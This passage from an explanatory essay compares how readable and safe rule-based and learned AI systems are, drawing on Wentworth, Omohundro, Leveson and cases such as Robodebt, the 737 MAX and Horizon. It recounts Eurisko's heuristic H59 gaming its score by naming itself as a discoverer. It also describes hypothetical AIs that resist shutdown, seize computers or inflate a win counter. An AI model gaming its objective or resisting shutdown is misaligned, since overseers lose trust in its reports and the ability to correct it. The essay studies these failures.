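The chance of *tbo* given *hfw* is still 18 per cent, and it still falls to 10 per cent once we learn *mrk*. But someone new to the code could no longer tell that it concerns the weather. Wentworth points out that the same code could describe a person whose sleep depends on room temperature and exercise, both of which vary with the season, and whose productivity the next day depends on sleep.

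McDermott (1976) proposed the same test in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which criticized habits in his own field. One of his targets, recounted in *Truly Part of You*, was programs that stored "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two nodes with English names. He advised the programmer to rename STATE-OF-MIND as something like G1073 and "see if he still admires his system". McDermott was worried about programs that only appear to understand things, while Wentworth applies the test to programs that people mistakenly think they understand.

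For Wentworth, interpreting a system means working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. In a neural network, a researcher might find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In a logical model, the researcher would have to ignore the label "tree" and check whether the node really tracks trees, and Wentworth thinks nobody can do this any better for nodes than for neurons. He even suggests that we are lucky deep learning is ahead, because its parts have no labels to give people a false sense of understanding.

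He is right about labels, but a hand-built system also connects its symbols to the world in other ways. In the one-line brake, $d$ means distance because an engineer connected it to a radar, and a tester can check the reading with a tape measure. Renaming it G1073 would change neither the connection nor the test. The connection can still be wrong. If the "rain" node takes its readings from a gauge that the sprinkler can reach, it represents water in the gauge, whatever it is called. Robodebt's formula made this kind of mistake by treating an average as what a person had earned. But people can look for such mistakes one input at a time.

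The argument is stronger for nodes that a program inferred from data and that no sensor feeds directly. One commenter under the essay thought the important word in "deep learning" was "learning". If someone chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, people could read that network too. If a program built a causal model with a billion intermediate nodes, nobody would have time to name them.

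Another reply under Wentworth's essay accepts his main point but calls the title too strong. A probabilistic model might need $M$ unlabelled parameters to solve a problem for which deep learning needs a much larger number, $N$. If $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. If $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The ratio is a thousand in both cases, so the difference in interpretability here depends on absolute size. There are only 120 ways to match five names to five nodes, and someone with a diary of the weather could probably find the right one. That method is hopeless for a trillion nodes. The commenter proposes a more defensible title, to the effect that systems of logic and probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

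Even a giant causal model might have an advantage, because its builders know from the start that it carries out Bayesian inference (the kind of calculation we just did for the pavement). If researchers discovered that a network was doing this on an enormous causal diagram, they would regard it as great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Critics of Wentworth made this point too, and it seems right. Knowing the procedure rules out some surprises, though it doesn't tell anyone what the nodes mean.

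### Whether the difficulty comes from the world

The reply about $M$ and $N$ leaves open whether a very capable system could have a small $M$. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, thinks it could not. Critics of deep learning often complain of "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning the blocks of numbers that make up a network. 1a3orn replies that the matrices are hard to read because of what they have learned. Image networks build up from detectors for lines and curves to detectors for eyes and faces. Text covers anything people can discuss, including things that never existed, so a model that predicts text well has to represent far more. 1a3orn considers it obvious that no other kind of model, trained on all human writing until it predicted text as well as GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), would turn out simpler.

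A theorem gives this view some support. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) cites Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be roughly that complex. A short program therefore cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, whether it uses logic or matrices.

In August 2025 members of the online forum LessWrong argued over whether opaque AI had always been inevitable. The opening post argued that anyone who hopes to write a readable general intelligence faces a dilemma, which it illustrated with the fact that tyres are usually black. If the source code includes that fact, it must also cover muddy tyres, tyres that were never black, and everything else people know, which makes it too long for anyone to grasp. If the source code leaves the fact out, it must be a learning procedure that finds out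 about tyres. That procedure could be short and clear and still produce an unreadable model, as happened with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Replacing the model's matrices with 175 billion unlabelled arrows in a causal diagram would not make it readable either.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, tried putting the facts in by hand. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Each assertion is readable, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about 42 years of full-time work, without considering how any two of them interact. Cyc also didn't reach the range of a language model. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence, though the company's secrecy makes this hard to judge.

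1a3orn seems right that a system with a language model's range must be very complicated, but some such systems may still be easier to read than others. Length alone doesn't determine how hard something is to read, since a telephone directory is long but easy to follow and a short program can baffle an expert. A researcher who disagreed with Wentworth mentioned the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. Each is too large for one person to understand fully, but people designed it in parts that they can explain separately. The reply was that a model covering everything from tyres to etiquette to mathematics might be a billion times more complicated than today's small demonstrations, and might not stay neatly structured at that size. Nobody has tested this at full scale.

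Researchers can test a smaller version of 1a3orn's claim by keeping the material and the performance about the same and changing only how they train the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports such a comparison, in which researchers forced most of a language model's weights to zero during training. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. When sparse and ordinary networks predicted text about equally well, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, which they can't do in ordinary networks.

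The circuits should have been about the same size if subject matter alone determined how hard a model is to read. Making a network sparser reduces its ability somewhat, although a larger sparse network can improve both ability and readability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the method needs substantially more computing than ordinary training, and that it remains difficult to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 had thousands of times more weights than that. On present evidence, the way people build a model makes a real difference to how readable it is, but nobody has shown that the difference is enough to make the largest models readable.

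### Choosing the weaker method

Even if every system as capable as a language model must be opaque, people could choose a less capable one. In the 2025 exchange, one participant argued that rule-based systems had lost to large numerical ones in the 1990s and would never catch up. This participant saw only two options: halt AI development worldwide, or build something smarter than people and hope that it treats them kindly. Another objected to the word "inevitable" and argued that if the numerical method would probably kill everyone and logic probably wouldn't, people should agree to use logic, even though it works worse. The first replied that logic would not work even with decades more effort, so there would be nothing to agree on.

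This pessimism is hard to fault at present for a general-purpose assistant, but most near-term uses are much narrower. Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards were about equally accurate, so a bank that preferred the more hand-built one would have lost very little accuracy. The loss would be large for a system that detects pedestrians in camera images. Whether a safer, weaker method is available depends on the job, so it is a mistake to apply the answer for general intelligence to a form that calculates a benefit.

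It also matters who would make the choice, because a bank can buy a scorecard without the whole AI field changing its methods. *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* is a forum discussion of designs that combine neural networks with symbols. One participant wrote that nobody knows of any such design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. Another asked who could make the whole field switch if somebody found one, given how much money has gone into current methods.

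Wyeth doubts that elegance would make AI much safer. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could be written, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". One of his reasons is that a perfectly compressed file has no remaining pattern to exploit, so it looks random. If understanding is a form of compression, a system that had learned a great deal would also look much like noise to anyone else. He calls all this intuitive speculation, and the argument may not carry over to real systems, which can be useful without compressing perfectly. His stronger argument is that safety depends on what a system optimises, and a short program can optimise the wrong thing. He still hopes that a deeper understanding of intelligence would let people choose the target more wisely. A commenter agreed that a well-understood design can block particular failures, but added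 that understanding often "just means you know how the AI will kill you".

### Readable objectives that are wrong

Early writers on AI danger worried mainly about goals that people could read. Many researchers at the time still expected advanced AI to reason with explicit symbols. If it did, its builders would write the goal themselves, and they would have to write it without a loophole.

Another argument was that a system's goals would become explicit even if they didn't start out that way. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, held that advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their builders counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, summarizes the argument and applies it equally to neural networks, theorem provers and production systems (collections of if–then rules). The argument is roughly that a system pursuing a goal will see that it could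 do better by improving its own software. But a careless change might alter the goal, so that the system would later pursue something else. To avoid this, it has to work out what its goal is, even if its builders left the goal implicit in an algorithm. It will therefore write the goal down as a *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a score.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent with circular preferences, which would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. If it pays $100 for each move to a city it prefers, after three moves it is back where it started and has lost $300. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid every loss of this kind only by behaving *as if* it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro concludes that a system able to rewrite itself will remove its inconsistencies and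 come closer to behaving this way.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the theorem shows inconsistent agents can be exploited, not that an AI will be driven to become consistent. An inconsistent AI might never meet anyone who exploits it. An agent can also behave as if it had a utility function without storing a formula anywhere, so the theorem doesn't imply that its goals can be read. Today's most capable systems are networks in which nobody can point to a utility function, which casts at least some doubt on a prediction about sufficiently powerful systems of every kind.

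Omohundro's warning about explicit goals holds up better than his prediction that goals will become explicit. He imagines a chess robot that wants only to win games. It resists being switched off because it could then win no more games, and it tries to take more computers because they would help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a theory that separates *final* goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals such as resources and survival, which serve almost any final goal. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) later examined the theory for weaknesses. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one exception, a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The goal "win at chess" sounds harmless, and a reader would have to work out its consequences to see the danger. The danger also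 depends on the robot being able to plan far beyond the chessboard. An ordinary chess program considers only moves, and a one-line brake doesn't plan at all.

A small mistake in wording the same robot's goal could also defeat its purpose. If its builders tell it to make its counter of games won as large as possible, it can add to the counter without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of what people want to happen in the world. That brings back Wentworth's problem, since the builders then need a symbol that keeps referring to games actually won, even when the system could benefit from breaking the connection.

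### Eurisko

A symbolic program did something very like this more than forty years ago. Before he started Cyc, Lenat wrote Eurisko, which searched for useful concepts and for new *heuristics* (rules of thumb) to guide its own search. It stored each concept as a record that included the concept's worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and its creator. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that every creator entry held Lenat's name at first, and that more and more of them named heuristics as the program ran. Eurisko stored heuristics as records too, so it could rate them and build new ones from old ones.

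Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program made. Its worth soon climbed to 999. The researchers were excited, but when they looked at the rule, they could not see what was so good about it. After watching it run, they found that whenever the program produced a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

This was specification gaming in a program written entirely in symbols. Lenat wanted heuristics that led to discoveries and measured this by recorded credit, but H59 scored well on that measure without contributing to the discoveries. Eurisko's rules could alter any of its code, including any safeguard against this sort of gaming, so the researchers finally put a small part of the program where the rules could not modify it. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible.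 By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

The system's builders could not find the problem just by reading H59. They had to watch the system's behaviour, as they would with a neural network. Once they had, they could trace the whole problem to a single named rule and see exactly how it worked, which few people can do when they find a network gaming its score.

H59 was also a rule that no person wrote. Eurisko learned symbolic rules, as do inductive logic programming systems, which derive logical rules from examples. Eurisko's behaviour is good evidence that replacing weights with symbols doesn't stop a learning system from gaming its objective. It is weaker evidence about rules that people write and then leave unchanged, because a fixed rule doesn't search for ways to raise its own score.

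Eurisko also found loopholes in the rules of a war game, where they were welcome. In the *Traveller* tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that ran to well over a hundred pages. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 enormous ships would be best. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Many of its designs exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

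One tiny ship was so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. If Eurisko's side was losing, it could leave that ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs, and start again. When Lenat explained this in the final, his opponent surrendered. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

Lenat was content for Eurisko to exploit loopholes because the aim was to win the tournament. He remarked that the program's lack of common sense helped it, since it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The same lack would be alarming in a system that allocates hospital beds. Lenat could also read the program's rules, so after every twelve hours or so of computing he looked through the results and deleted heuristics he thought invalid. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and Eurisko with about 40 per cent.

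### How large a rule set people can still read

Lenat's morning inspections would not scale to a trillion rules, and few rule sets in use are as small as five nodes. Models become hard to read well before they reach that size. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) lists deep decision trees and regressions with hundreds of inputs and complex interactions as models that people can no longer really interpret. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that this depends on what "readable" means. Nobody can work through a simple weighted sum in their head if it has very many inputs. If engineers have processed the inputs heavily to make the sum accurate, the individual weights may stop meaning anything, and a network that works on raw data can be easier to interpret in that respect.

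Even a short list of rules can mislead a careful reader. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example of a *decision list*, in which a computer tries rules in order and applies the first one that fits. In the example, the second rule applies because of features 2, 4 and 6, and the output is 0. The correct explanation for the output is features 3, 4 and 6. When feature 3 is 0, the first rule cannot apply, and when features 4 and 6 are also 1, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 2, because a later rule gives the same answer if the second does not apply. Someone who looked only at the second rule would wrongly include feature 2 and miss feature 3. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found that rule-based models from well-known software toolkits have faults that undermine their supposed readability. Programs had learned these rules, but the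 order of rules matters in the same way when people write them.

A one-line braking rule or a ten-line eligibility test is small enough to avoid most of these problems. Checking what its symbols refer to involves only a few sensors or database fields, because the rule leaves out nearly everything else about the world. Those omissions also cause failures, as when the braking rule fails on ice. Being readable prevents that failure only if someone reads the rule, thinks of ice, and has the authority to change it.

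A rule set that could do as many things as a language model would probably be as unreadable as Wentworth and 1a3orn expect, and if it could rewrite its own rules, it might well do what Eurisko did. But nobody has built one, so these dangers are predictions, while large networks are already in use. The harder near-term cases are rule sets with thousands of interacting lines, because a person can read any one line and still give the wrong reason for a decision, as with the decision list.

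## The view that ordinary software and institutions cause more harm

Some safety engineers and computer scientists think the choice between rules and learning matters less than it seems. In their view, software usually does harm because an organisation asked it for the wrong thing, gave its output too much authority, or ignored the people who said it was wrong. Any of this can happen with a neural network, a spreadsheet or a paper form. In some of the worst cases, anyone with access to the code could have read the program's specified objectives.

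### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures, such as a stuck valve followed by a silent alarm. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this explanation suits machinery such as pumps better than software, because code doesn't wear out. Software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe where it is used. Leveson writes that most software-related losses come from errors in the *requirements*, the description of what the program is supposed to do. The developers either assumed something false about the system they were controlling or didn't plan for a condition that later arose. The one-line brake on ice would be an example of failing to plan for a condition.

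Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, a person or program, chooses actions using a *process model*, a representation of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when every part works. The one-line brake's process model contains only distance and closing speed, so it doesn't account for ice on the road.

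Controllers also form a hierarchy. An engineer controls the design of the brake, a manager controls the engineer's budget and deadlines, and a regulator decides whether the car may be sold. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's claim that accidents result from inadequate control "at each level" of development and operation. She illustrates this with the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. Alarms and level sensors there did not work, mostly because managers had put off maintenance. Company audits had identified serious risks, but nobody intervened, and staff learned not to report problems to their superiors.

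Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. This definition helps a designer decide what to fix, but it gives no number for comparing a learned brake with a hand-written one, which the formula for $\Delta$ was meant to provide. Her statement about requirements errors also cites only her own 2012 book and a study from 1992, so it is weak evidence about deep learning. She does think the technique matters, since she expects AI to make it harder for operators of industrial plants to understand what the automation is doing. In her terms, a learned controller may have a process model that nobody can inspect.

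The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about control. In *Normal Accidents*, he identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, describes them as *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways, and *tight coupling*, where a lack of slack lets trouble in one part spread before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island had both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought them inevitable, even if rare.

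Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. According to the publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a test of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. Complex interactions and tight coupling can arise however the software is built, but learning could make the interactions more complex, since nobody can list in advance how a large network will respond to its surroundings. Automation of either kind tends to tighten coupling when it removes the clerk who used to look at a file before it moved on.

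### Tools that do not work, and organisations that trust them

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that critics and promoters of AI both wrongly assume that the products work. They selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a crowdsourced list of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted the causes into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

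Idaho officials built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. They had to throw out two-thirds of the records before fitting it because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries. When recipients appealed against sudden cuts, the hearing staff said they had no authority or expertise to question the result. In Michigan, the MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. One person it flagged went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues point out that not all such benefit systems use machine learning.

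One of their examples did use speech technology. After journalists exposed cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain, the testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for others. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the method, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 errors. A government that does not know which figure is closer should not cancel visas based on the results, whatever method produced them.

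The 283 cases don't show how much harm ordinary software does by comparison, because Raji and colleagues included only technology promoted as AI, machine learning or data-driven. They also set aside failures of the surrounding organisation to concentrate on the product itself. In 2022, they dismissed worries about systems too capable to control as extremely premature. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, so "it doesn't work" is now a much weaker answer to those worries, though it is still worth asking whether a product such as a fraud detector works.

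In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a broader version of this view. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and through the organisations that adopted them. They argue that risk arises mainly when someone puts a system to use, so developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulators filling the gaps. Familiar engineering methods can help without requiring anyone to know what a network's goals are. A *fail-safe* puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, a *circuit breaker* halts it when it crosses a preset limit, and the principle of *least privilege* gives it access only to what its task requires.

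Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They also expect organisations to find most misaligned systems early, because a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would not send it on another errand, let alone put it in charge of a factory.

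Many organisations are not that careful. Raji and colleagues report that New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a learned tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such failures as a reason why adoption in risky fields will be slow, but the caution they rely on did not stop hospitals from adopting this tool.

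AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to AI-related harm, but they admit that the American federal government is not well known for competence at the tasks involved. If bad institutions cause most of the harm, a remedy that depends on competent government is difficult to carry out.

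### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for social security overpayments. The law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight. The tax office had figures for longer periods, so the scheme divided each figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose that someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, let the full benefit be A$600 a fortnight, and let it fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. For a fortnightly income $y$ of at least A$200, the benefit is

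$$b(y) = \max\big(0,\; 600 - 0.5\,(y - 200)\big)$$

The person correctly claims nothing while working and the full A$600 a fortnight afterwards. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns an income of A$1,000 to each, including those in which the person had no job.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
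| Benefit paid per fortnight | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$400 |

Thirteen supposed overpayments of A$400 add up to a debt of A$5,200, although the person owes nothing. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but people with steady earnings are not the most likely to move on and off benefits. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that the judge who approved an earlier settlement said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many recipients had no stable income.

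When the figures did not match, an official could have asked the employer for payslips before a wrong estimate became a debt. Instead, the scheme required the recipient to explain the mismatch, and anyone who did not give enough information was treated as owing the money. The government then took repayments from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, or roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission heard that the scheme led to at least three suicides, the BBC reports in *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

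Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began, according to the Royal Commission's account, which Beach quotes at length. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, ministers learned from a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved it. Tribunals later rejected averaging repeatedly, but the government carried on. The Commission concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended.

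The faulty calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was arithmetic written by people, a kind of rule that the EU's AI Act excludes. It took much longer to work out who had known the scheme was unlawful than to find the error. In 2021 a judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start, and he approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public. Claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared, and the government agreed to a second settlement.

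The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier A$112 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, gives March 2027 as the expected end of the fixed payments. The first individually assessed payments are not due until mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The affair has cost the government over A$2.4 billion, whereas ministers had expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion.

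### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an older airliner with new, larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, so it added control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS was meant to move the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

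The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS would push the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off, and 157 people died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

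MCAS worked as its designers intended in both crashes. In Leveson's terms, a faulty sensor had corrupted the system's process model, and the requirements did not include a check against the other sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the Lion Air sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. They also criticised the reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the manuals. In its 2020 report, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test.

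Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems fits this case much better than it fits Robodebt. The pilots had seconds to understand an interaction between a sensor, a program and the tail, and Boeing had not told them that the program existed. Robodebt calculated debts from a simple average, and weeks or months passed before a debt led to a deduction, so tight coupling does not explain why the scheme was hard to stop.

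### Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, most of whom ran their branches as independent businesses, used it to record sales and cash. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office generally treated the subpostmaster as liable for the difference and could itself prosecute them for theft or false accounting.

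Bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software made branch accounts show money missing when none was. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. It then showed £24,000 missing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff had been able to change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

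The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the human cost and the compensation schemes. Some people had to pay small sums while others went to prison, an ordeal Williams calls "disastrous" in the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 contemplated suicide. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, although they kept insisting it was accurate.

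When the Post Office responded to that volume, it had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, its chair reports in *We apologise unreservedly*. Williams had not yet published his findings on how the disaster happened. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as very unlikely. Police were waiting for the report before recommending criminal charges over the Post Office's conduct.

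The bugs led to prison sentences because managers and courts treated the software's output as authoritative. Since 1999, courts in England and Wales had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters did not hold the logs containing that evidence. In a company where nobody had the power to prosecute, the same bugs would have caused arguments about money.

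### Whether a traceable fault does less harm

Defenders of rule-based systems reply that the programs followed their code, so investigators could find each fault, explain it exactly and correct it. With a learned system that has an opaque objective, they argue, investigators might know only that the results were bad.

The 737 MAX best illustrates this reply. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, does nothing if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. The FAA could examine these changes before it let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. If MCAS had been a neural network, retraining it on more examples of broken sensors would probably have helped too, but nobody could have predicted its new behavior as precisely.

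Traceability helped with redress in Robodebt. The unlawful step was one known calculation, so the government could identify the debts that depended on it, and the settlement sorts people into categories on that basis. If a learned score had raised the debts, officials could still have listed everyone it flagged, but they would have had to check each case to find out which debts were real.

The reply works less well for Horizon. A fault can be traced only by someone who has access to the system and enough time to study it. Horizon's behaviour also followed from its code, but there was a great deal of code, and the people it harmed had no access to it. The inquiry into what happened involved 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen in *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

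To see whether traceability also *prevents* harm, it helps to divide the life of a fault in two. Let $r$ be the number of people wronged each month and $h$ the average harm to each. Then

$$\text{harm} \approx r\,h\,\big(T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{act}}\big)$$

where $T_{\text{find}}$ is the time until somebody identifies the fault and $T_{\text{act}}$ is the further time until somebody with authority stops it. Readable code can shorten $T_{\text{find}}$. It does nothing directly about $T_{\text{act}}$.

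For Robodebt, $T_{\text{find}}$ was zero, because the lawyers had objected before the scheme started, and $T_{\text{act}}$ was more than four years. If the 433,000 people received their debts at an even rate over 52 months, about 8,300 received them each month, and about 280,000 received them after the beginning of 2017, when, in the Royal Commission's view, the problems were plain. More readable code probably would not have spared them.

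Within ten days of the first MAX crash, the FAA warned airlines that a false sensor reading could push the nose down, and Boeing was soon working on new software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second MAX crashed 132 days after the first. Being able to trace the fault did not prevent that crash, though it may well have prevented a third.

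In two of the three cases, people with access understood the fault in time to prevent much of the harm, but their organisations did not act. This is good evidence that being able to read a system is not enough, but it does not show that readability is worthless. Somebody has to find a fault before anyone can act on it, and that could take much longer with an opaque system. The lawyers could give their warning because the proposal was simple enough to compare with the statute, and a department that wanted to obey the law would have benefited from it.

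The cases are even weaker evidence on whether rules are more dangerous than learning. They are famous because they went wrong, and they leave out the enormous number of pensions, tax bills and flight controls that hand-written code handles correctly. They also come from a period when learned systems seldom had this kind of authority. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used modern language-model designs. Simple software was doing most of this work, so a tally of past disasters will contain a lot of it. Such a tally helps show how much each kind of system has contributed in total, but not what would have happened if a neural network had done the same jobs. The British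 visa cancellations suggest that an uncritical government can do much the same damage with voice recognition.

It may also be a mistake to treat technique and institution as competing causes of harm, because the choice of system matters more at an institution that catches fewer errors. Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 decisions, and a careful one catches 90 per cent of its system's errors before they cause harm while a careless one catches 10 per cent. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the careful agency harms 100 people and the careless one 900. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, they harm 200 and 1,800. The institution makes a ninefold difference and the technique only a twofold one, as people who blame institutions would expect. But the worse system harms 100 more people at the careful agency and 900 more at the careless one.

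## The view that misuse and human error are the larger sources

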